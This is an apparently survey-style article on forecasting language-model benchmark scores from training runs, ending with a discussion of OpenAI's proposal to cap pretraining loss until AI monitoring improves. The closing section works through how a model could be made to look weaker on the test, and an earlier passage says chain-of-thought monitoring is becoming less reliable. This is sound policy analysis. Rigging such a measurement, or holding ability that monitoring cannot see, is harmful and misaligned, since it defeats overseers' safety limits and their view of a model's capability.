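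The team scored each forecast by its skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error from repeating the last observed value. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a skill of 0.66. LC-PFN reached 0.62 using only the curve, so the language model's extra information helped very little. Curves from related past runs were more useful and cut the error by 39%. On sparsely logged runs from the public, every method lost most of its skill, and none reliably identified runs that would later fail.

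The language models ranked runs much more accurately when the code contained the information needed to rank them. In one set of runs, a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both ordered all 36 pairs correctly, while picking the run that was currently ahead was right only 46% of the time. All the pairs come from one set of experiments, so the models may not do as well on others.

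### Proxy metrics from expert solutions

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the steps of a correct solution well. Patel, Reddy and colleagues use this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They feed a worked solution, written by a person or a strong model, through a checkpoint and record how well it predicts each token. This takes one pass per solution, and the checkpoint doesn't have to generate any text.

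At each token they compute ten statistics, such as the probability of the expert's token, its rank among all tokens, and whether it is among the model's five most likely choices. They then average each statistic m with weights w:

proxy metric = Σ (m × w) / Σ w

Eight weighting schemes emphasize different tokens, such as rare ones or those the model is uncertain about, for a total of 80 proxy metrics. Suppose a solution has four tokens, and each of the first three is among the model's top five choices for its position, but the fourth is not. With equal weights, the metric is 0.75. If the fourth token is rare and has a weight of 1.0, while the others have 0.2 each, the metric falls to 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38.

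Patel (2026) argues in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* that a few worked solutions will always be easier to obtain than a complete test environment. That seems right for tests that need human graders or laboratory work, although somebody still has to be able to solve the problems.

The strongest results are for ranking models. The team tested 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They used scores on four benchmarks to learn how to combine the 80 metrics, then used the combination to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric chosen the same way and 0.36 for loss on web text. The combination needs known scores for a good number of models, so a developer can't apply it to a single run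 alone.

On the DataDecide datasets, one metric ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. Ranking by the small models' own benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. The team selected that metric from the 80 after computing the results, so a developer who has to choose a metric in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

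To predict accuracy levels, they used checkpoints from one run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They fitted accuracy to a proxy metric over the first 80,000 steps, then predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The average error across ten fairly easy benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

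The proxy was the best predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag it missed by 0.3 points, while the loss curve missed by 9.4. But on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, and the compute curve was almost exactly right. A real forecast also has to extrapolate the proxy to the end of the run. In a separate test on the six hard benchmarks, a power law extrapolated it over a fourfold increase in compute with an error of about 3% of the metric's range. The team has not forecast accuracy levels on those benchmarks or tested mixture-of-experts models.

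### Probes that read activations

A probe is a small model trained to extract information from a larger model's activations. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, use one to estimate whether a checkpoint would answer a question correctly, without making it write the answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Have one checkpoint answer each training question eight times, and record the share of correct answers.
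2. Train the probe to predict that share from the activations the question produces. The best design is a small transformer whose layers each take in activations from the matching layer of the large model.
3. Feed new questions to later checkpoints and average the probe's predictions.

AUROC measures how well the probe separates questions that a checkpoint usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. It is the chance that a random question of the first kind gets a higher prediction than a random question of the second, so guessing gives 0.5. On six benchmarks with an OLMo 3 checkpoint, the probe averaged 0.789, compared with 0.580 for a predictor based on loss. Its scores ranged from 0.674 on MMLU to 0.916 on HumanEval, though the HumanEval test used only 64 problems.

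The probe evaluated a checkpoint in about 3 minutes instead of 47. For reasoning models, which write long answers, it was 232 times as fast. A probe trained at step 200,000 still scored 0.751 on the final checkpoint, so a team doesn't have to retrain it for every checkpoint.

The probe needs the activations of the checkpoint it evaluates, so it doesn't forecast the finished model's scores. It could supply frequent scores for a forecasting method such as NeuNeu, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee those scores are accurate, because a probe can learn which questions are hard for any model and still miss a change in the overall score.

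A test with damaged checkpoints shows how serious this is. The team added random noise to the weights of one checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Probe's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Mild noise | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Strong noise | 29.2% | 45.6% |

The strong noise lowered the score by 20.5 points, but the estimate fell by only 6. AUROC for probes trained at four different steps stayed above 0.75. A team could use the probe to detect that something has gone wrong, but would still have to run the real benchmark to measure how bad it is.

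### Fine-tuning to find where an ability will emerge

When a checkpoint scores at chance, fine-tuning can reveal how close it is to an ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OpenLLaMA checkpoints on each benchmark's training questions. Scores began to rise at a higher loss than with ordinary prompting, so weaker checkpoints showed the ability once fine-tuned. With more fine-tuning data, scores began to rise at an even higher loss.

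They describe scores with a line that bends once:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score before the bend, A the slope after it, L the pretraining loss and E the loss threshold, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tune many weak checkpoints on different amounts of data and fit all the constants together. They then extrapolate D, the number of fine-tuning examples, down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. With made-up constants of k = 0.2, α = 0.5 and C = 1.6 and natural logarithms, scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.18 with 5,000 examples and 2.10 with 500. With 5 examples in a prompt, scores would not begin to rise until the loss fell to 1.85.

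Snell and colleagues fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and a test of grammatical judgement, it predicted the point at which the ability appeared to within 0.1 nats. They then left out later checkpoints to see how early the method works. On MMLU and GSM8K, it needed checkpoints up to about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared, and on the other two tasks it needed about half.

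Their margin for success is generous enough to cover the effect on loss of a more than fourfold increase in model size. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters with a trillion training tokens lowers the loss by 0.097 nats. Many of the actual errors were much smaller.

They also tried a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark, on which Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No larger LLaMA 2 model exists to test this prediction.

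The method predicts where an ability starts, not the finished model's score. It also correctly predicted which of two versions of OpenLLaMA's training data would produce the ability at a higher loss on a shared validation text, but one pair is very little evidence that it can rank datasets.

Hints can also reveal an ability early, without further training. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed models each worked solution with half the words hidden, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations scored more than 7% on GSM8K. Ranking nearly equal models by one hinted answer per problem was also as accurate as ranking them by five ordinary answers.

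Internal precursors can cause false alarms. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* includes experiments on ten models that could not acquire the target ability. They were trained on an artificial language in which the precursor was useful for something else, and the precursor appeared in all ten. Also requiring an early change in behaviour removed every false alarm.

### Evidence for levels and for rankings

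Rankings help a team choose among candidates, but a team with only one large run in progress needs a level.

| Method | Predicting a level | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeuNeu | Shown on classification tasks, up to 12 billion parameters | Shown for pairs of runs |
| Small models, as in DataDecide | Not the aim | Shown for 25 datasets |
| Language models given settings and code | Shown for training curves, not benchmarks | Shown in a few sets of runs |
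| Proxy metrics | Shown on easy benchmarks in one run | Shown for 18 models and 25 datasets |
| Activation probes | Rough estimates for existing checkpoints only | Shown for questions, not for runs |
| Fine-tuning | Predicts the loss at which scores start to rise, not the final score | One pair of datasets |
| Hints | Shown across model sizes, not within a run | Shown for models of similar ability |

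## Whether forecasts survive post-training

These methods all forecast the scores of a base model, but developers release a post-trained one. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, access to tools such as a code interpreter, and longer reasoning before each answer can all raise scores after pretraining ends. Krajewski and colleagues, whose law predicts accuracy directly from compute, warn that instruction tuning and preference optimization can change accuracy in ways their fits don't cover.

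How much a base-model forecast misses depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models of similar pretraining compute. The base models were close behind on MMLU-Pro but far behind on hard competition mathematics and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

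### Ranking models before fine-tuning

If post-training improves every candidate by about the same amount, however large, the base model with the lowest loss should stay ahead. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested this by continuing the training of a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, each for 100 billion tokens, varying the training objective, the data mix and the filtering. They then fine-tuned all 50 variants and checked how often each pre-training indicator ranked a pair of models in the wrong order.

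| Fine-tuned task | Errors using perplexity | Errors using a few-shot score | Errors using a trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense | 69.4% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 63.4% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Answering from memory | 66.9% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

The few-shot score is the base model's accuracy at answering questions from retrieved documents, with five worked examples in the prompt. The classifier combines this score with two similar scores and two kinds of perplexity. Like Patel and colleagues' proxy metrics, it needs models whose results are already known, here 30 fine-tuned variants.

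Perplexity did worse than guessing because the better model tended to have the higher perplexity. Picking that model would have been wrong only 31% to 37% of the time, about as good as the few-shot score on common sense. A likely reason is that some variants learned to fill in missing stretches of text instead of only predicting the next token, which probably hurt their ordinary perplexity but helped with fine-tuning. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on filling in missing text, the error fell to between 30% and 39%.

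This result is less of a problem for a team comparing checkpoints of one run, where the objective doesn't change, than for a team choosing between recipes. The classifier was also wrong more often on pairs with similar final performance, where a wrong choice makes little difference. *The Magic Correlations*, which also compares rankings before and after fine-tuning, reports that their reliability varies dramatically.

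### Models that train for too long

A longer run can lower the loss and still produce a worse model after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from the training run of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions, tuning the learning rate for each. The base model improved throughout the run. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also did worse on common-sense and science questions, falling to about the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion.

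These checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. EvoLM's comparison of checkpoints with completed runs suggests that this can affect fine-tuned scores. To remove the difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and annealed each one to a learning rate of zero. They then added random noise to the weights and measured the loss again. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained longer. Early in training, the loss without noise fell faster than the increase from noise grew, so the loss with noise fell too. Later, the increase from noise grew faster, and the loss with noise rose.

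Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Higher learning rates changed the weights more and made the turning point come earlier. A lower rate delays it, but the model then learns less from the fine-tuning data.

The decline in OLMo-1B began after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, which they didn't establish, most large models finish training well before it would begin. MAI-Base-2, for example, had 625 tokens per active parameter. The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning.

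Other work reports milder effects. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also finds that longer pretraining makes a model's behavior more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. But chat models made from late checkpoints won nearly 50% of comparisons against one made from the final checkpoint, so the last part of pretraining neither helped nor hurt much. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that weights specialized for many different tasks lie densely around a pretrained model's weights. If so, a small change to the weights can help as well as harm.

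Pretraining settings can help a model hold up better through post-training. *TailSFT* (2026) cites work in which flatter solutions reduced forgetting after post-training, and other work in which learning-rate schedules that gave weaker results before fine-tuning gave better results after it. Such choices, including Microsoft AI's relatively high final learning rate, would look harmful in a forecast that covered only the base model.

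### Checkpoints that look alike

Two models can have nearly the same scores even after fine-tuning and then respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint and trained each on a different kind of text for 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the checkpoint had already seen. They then fine-tuned all six identically. The copies scored within about a point of each other on instruction following, general ability and refusal of harmful requests.

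The next stage was preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. It made all the copies refuse less often. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the copy whose pretraining ended on ordinary web pages, and by 24.0 points for the copy whose pretraining ended on text about unsafe requests and critiques of them. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap.

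The safety text had this effect only when it came last, and the effect nearly vanished when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion. Real mid-training stages are much longer (OLMo 2's took up around 1% of training or more), so the effect could matter there, though these stages use a broad mix of data rather than a single kind of text.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares two checkpoints from later in a run. After the same training on mathematics, the checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. A developer extrapolating the base model's scores would have expected the later checkpoint to do at least as well. One pair of checkpoints can't show how common such reversals are.

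### Starting points for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model answers each problem several times, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored above the average for that problem. When the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Suppose model X solves every problem 30% of the time, while model Y always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. Y scores higher with one attempt. But if each model answers a problem eight times, X gives a mix of right and wrong answers 94% of the time and Y never does, so only X can improve. The difference shows up in pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@100 is almost 100% for X but still 40% for Y.

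Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found this kind of reversal in a 3-billion-parameter coding model. As they fine-tuned it for longer, its best pass@10 after reinforcement learning fell from 0.806 to 0.481, and checkpoints with higher one-attempt scores before reinforcement learning tended to score lower after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* collects many other cases, including some where the fine-tuned model ended up substantially worse than a base model that skipped fine-tuning. It recommends pass@k with a large k and loss on held-out reasoning examples as better indicators.

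A checkpoint with a high one-attempt score can have other problems too. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to use tools and started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the data. The runs from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints both collapsed, even though the 16-pass checkpoint had a higher one-attempt score than the 8-pass one. During reinforcement learning, the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model should assign the same probability to each token, and the mismatch between them was about five times larger for the 16-pass checkpoint. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that example solutions can also make a checkpoint a poor starting point, because they contain correct steps that the model would rarely take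 by itself, and learning these steps can interfere with later reinforcement learning.

Pass@k can overstate a model's ability because the model can guess. On a four-option test, random answers give a pass@16 of 99%. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes checking a sample of the successful attempts for valid reasoning and measuring whether the model can carry out each step separately. If the model can do the steps but never produces a whole solution, reinforcement learning may have nothing to reward. Qu found this in three small models on artificial tasks, where some checkpoints performed every step reliably but did not improve until a modest amount of training on combined steps made complete solutions possible.

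A more direct test is to run reinforcement learning on a mid-run checkpoint, much like a trial anneal. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), this raised the GSM8K score of a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining from about 2% to about 18%. Results at that stage depended heavily on the random seed, and the paper warns that this variation doesn't show in the training reward, so a single trial on an early checkpoint isn't enough.

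### From pretraining loss to scores after reinforcement learning

When the recipe stays fixed, pretraining loss can still predict the final model's performance well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess because full experiments on large language models would have cost too much. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single correct solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the one-attempt score well at any given amount of reinforcement-learning compute.

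They describe the score during reinforcement learning with a straight line in the logarithm of compute C:

score = reference score + slope × log₁₀(C / reference compute)

For example, if the slope were 8 points per tenfold increase in compute and the reference score were 30%, ten times the compute would give 38%. The slope grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Models with longer pretraining therefore started better and improved faster, so a forecast that adds a fixed number of points for post-training would underestimate the models with the most pretraining.

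Shen and colleagues varied model size and training length but kept the objective and data source the same. Loss also predicts a base model's scores best under these conditions. Zeng and colleagues varied different things, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Chess is far simpler than language, and the vocabulary here has 81 tokens, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. That is at most 200 tokens per parameter, so this result doesn't conflict with the damage Springer and colleagues saw at 2,500 tokens per parameter.

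The prediction works less well for scores that allow many attempts. In the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell. On easy puzzles, training mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves that it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

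### Extrapolating the reinforcement-learning run

Once reinforcement learning has begun, a developer can forecast its outcome from its own early results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to develop a method for this. They replaced the power law of pretraining with a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

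R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the value R would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 45,000. The evidence for both is a chart, not an error figure. Three repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so a smaller difference between two recipes is weak evidence that one is better.

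These forecasts cover a factor of two or three in compute, while the best forecasts of pretraining loss cover a factor of more than 100. The ceiling is hard to estimate from a shorter range of compute. The table compares two curves with made-up constants, both starting at 20%. The curve with a 60% ceiling has B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, and the curve with a 70% ceiling has B = 0.87 and C_mid = 6,360 GPU-hours.

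| GPU-hours | Success rate, 60% ceiling | Success rate, 70% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| 16,000 | 52.0% | 54.6% |
| 32,000 | 55.6% | 60.2% |

After 8,000 GPU-hours the curves differ by less than a point, which ordinary noise would hide. Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs stopped long before levelling off. The middle of the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so the long log-linear improvement Microsoft AI reports from its own reinforcement learning is consistent with a run still some way below its ceiling.

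Khatri and colleagues also tested which parts of the recipe change the ceiling and which only change how fast a run approaches it.

| Change to the recipe | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Replacing the DAPO training objective with CISPO or GSPO | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
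| Using more problems per training step | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Dropping problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time | Higher ceiling |
| Updating the answer-generating model continuously | Faster, nearly the same ceiling |
| Changing how rewards are normalized | Little difference |

Longer answers and larger batches both look worse early on, so a team that kept whichever run was ahead would reject them. The effects also depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues started from their finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling. The 32-bit calculation, which had made a large difference before, hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the mixture of experts. A ceiling measured under one recipe is a poor guide to what the same base model could achieve under another.

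The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a forecast that is accurate on them may not hold for a benchmark. Scores on AIME 2024 rose with the success rate, but runs with small batches stagnated on benchmarks while still improving on the held-out problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such extrapolations varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics the two models' scores moved in opposite directions.

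Whether post-training raises or lowers a score can also depend on how many attempts the model gets, so forecasters need to specify that number. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics usually raised the one-attempt score but lowered the score with 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024.

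Forecasts of a reinforcement-learning run miss the gain from combining its checkpoints, which can produce a better model than any single checkpoint on the training curve. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined a highly accurate checkpoint with a competitive one from the same finished run that wrote shorter answers. The combinations beat every checkpoint on the observed training curves for two 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models and a 7-billion-parameter coding model.

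### Attainable scores at a given compute

A developer can't fit any of these curves to a base model that doesn't exist yet, so Zhang and colleagues use results from other models. They collected scores for about 5,000 and tested some 2,400 more, all with known or estimated pretraining compute. For each benchmark, they fitted a logistic curve of score against the logarithm of pretraining compute, placed so that 98% of post-trained models score below it. This curve, which they call the capability boundary, estimates the score that good post-training can reach, so a typical model will score lower.

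| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10^24 operations |
| --- | --- |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% |
| BBH (difficult BIG-bench tasks) | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge from many subjects) | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% |

The study tested whether the boundary lasts by dividing the models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitting the boundary to one period and checking it against the next. The boundary was meant to lie above 98% of models. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent IFEval, more second-period models than intended scored above the boundary fitted to the first period.

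The 2-point figure is an error in the share of models above the boundary, not in their scores. At most 4% of newer models beat the boundary, when 2% should have. A boundary set far too high would also pass this test, because no model would reach it and the error would be exactly 2 points. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the penalty they had used for fitting, which does increase when the boundary is too high, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. But at this quantile, a point too high adds only a forty-ninth as much to the penalty as a point too low. Using compute reduced the average error in coverage only modestly, from 3.6 points for a single fixed score to 2.2 for the curve.

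In a separate fit that uses model size and release date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations, so the 94% here and the 53.9% in the table correspond to roughly the same amount of pretraining compute. Most of the difference probably comes from better data and post-training.

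A developer can therefore trust an old boundary more for knowledge than for mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries still held on most tasks, and mathematics was again the main exception. The mathematics boundary had risen mostly at the high-compute end, where the largest new runs fall. The researchers tested each boundary only within the range of compute that both periods shared, so its accuracy for a run larger than any before it is unknown.

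## Using loss as a limit on training and release

A loss forecast could also help developers decide whether to go ahead with a run. In the essay that accompanied OpenAI's published losses on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that frontier developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify the limit, the milestone, or who would check that companies comply.

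### The test and the published losses

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured it on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. It reports log-perplexity, which is the loss in nats per token.

Microsoft was the first company to respond with its own figure. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced the same day that MAI-Base-2 had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft used the test with OpenAI's permission, and its model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. The table combines OpenAI's figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with those reported in Faisal's *Microsoft Puts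 Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (2026) and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 |
| MAI-1 Base (Microsoft) | 0.878 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 |
| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | 0.819 |
| OpenAI model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 |

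Microsoft's scaling law predicted a final loss of 0.804 for MAI-Base-2, but on different text, so the similarity to 0.819 means nothing.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, or in 2.7 years at the rate of the previous years.

The faster rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. OpenAI's chart can't settle this because it plots loss against date. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) asks for the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from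 that of better methods.

### Applying a limit to a run

Suppose the limit is 0.70. Before the run, the developer uses its scaling ladder to forecast the final loss on the common test. During the run, it measures each checkpoint on the same text. If the ladder's loss at the halfway point was 1.03 times its final loss, a halfway checkpoint with a loss of 0.716 implies a final loss of 0.695. The run's loss is still above the limit, but it is on course to fall below it near the end.

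How much warning this gives depends on the forecast error. The table assumes normally distributed errors of about 0.3% and 1%, the range of the better loss forecasts.

| Standard error of the forecast | Chance of crossing 0.70 if the forecast is 0.695 | Forecast that keeps the chance of crossing at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 99% | 0.703 |
| 0.007 | 76% | 0.712 |

A developer with the less accurate forecast would have to aim for a loss about 0.012 above the limit. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, that is about four weeks of progress, which is fairly little to give up for a safety margin.

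The agreement would also have to state which checkpoint counts. A developer could stop just before the final anneal and report a loss above the limit, even though a short anneal would bring it below. Limiting the loss after a trial anneal, or the loss of averaged checkpoints, would prevent this. A late switch to data with more code could also suddenly lower the loss on a code test, and a ladder trained without the switch would not predict the drop.

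### The case for loss

Measuring loss takes one pass over a fixed text, with no need to build tasks or grade answers. Loss also has no maximum score for models to reach. Pachocki argues that benchmarks for specific abilities quickly lose their usefulness as models improve, while perplexity has stayed informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of METR's latest capability update that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

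Loss also reflects better training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 operations, some far less. A limit of 10^26 operations per run would have allowed most of them, including models that advanced the frontier.

The biggest practical advantage of a limit on loss is probably that developers can predict loss well. A 1% error in forecasting a loss of 0.70 is 0.007 nats, or 16 days of progress at the 2026 rate. Forecasts of benchmark scores are much less reliable, so a limit on scores would make runs harder to plan.

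Limiting pretraining in particular could also help keep models easier to monitor. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. He reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning. A model with a lower pretraining loss may therefore have more ability that monitoring its written reasoning can't detect. This would justify tying a loss limit to progress in monitoring, although nobody has shown how much a given fall in loss weakens monitoring.

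### Comparing companies

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and supported sharing such data. But Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) raises the same problem for any shared limit, since the tokenizer, vocabulary size and choice of text all change the measured value.

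Even OpenAI's curve may have this problem. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the older figures. If the new tokens are longer, uncorrected figures would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test. Suleyman suggested bits per byte for later comparisons between companies with different tokenizers. Bits per byte has its own biases, but Microsoft's result shows that at least two companies can already be compared.

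The choice of text is harder to settle. Toby Ord, a philosopher, objected that newer models train more on code, so a code test may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by measuring the loss of models with downloadable weights on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and the choice of mix didn't change his main result. Losses on individual datasets correlated less consistently, so a common test should probably combine several. A limit measured only on code could also miss a model trained mainly for another field, such as biology.

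OpenAI has acknowledged having little held-out code. If the losses on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over 1 million independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.002 nats, while the average over 10,000 would have a standard error of 0.02 nats. Tokens from the same file resemble each other, so the real errors would be larger. Two models tested on the same text share much of this error, so their ranking is more reliable than either model's distance from a fixed limit.

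Contamination has a different effect here than on benchmarks. A model that has seen the test text gets a lower loss, so it reaches the limit too early. This inconveniences an honest developer but doesn't allow a dangerous model to pass. Using fresh text avoids contamination, but the organizers would then have to remeasure old models and restate the limit for every new test.

### Making a strong model look weak

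The greater danger is that a developer raises its model's measured loss on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite.

A subtler version would get around a limit. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and its developer trains it to give one correct token in 200 a probability 55 times too low. The penalty on that token rises by about 4 nats, so the average loss rises by 0.02, to 0.71. The model now appears to comply with a minimum loss of 0.70, and a short period of further training would probably undo the change. Kaplan also considers this kind of evasion nearly effortless, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

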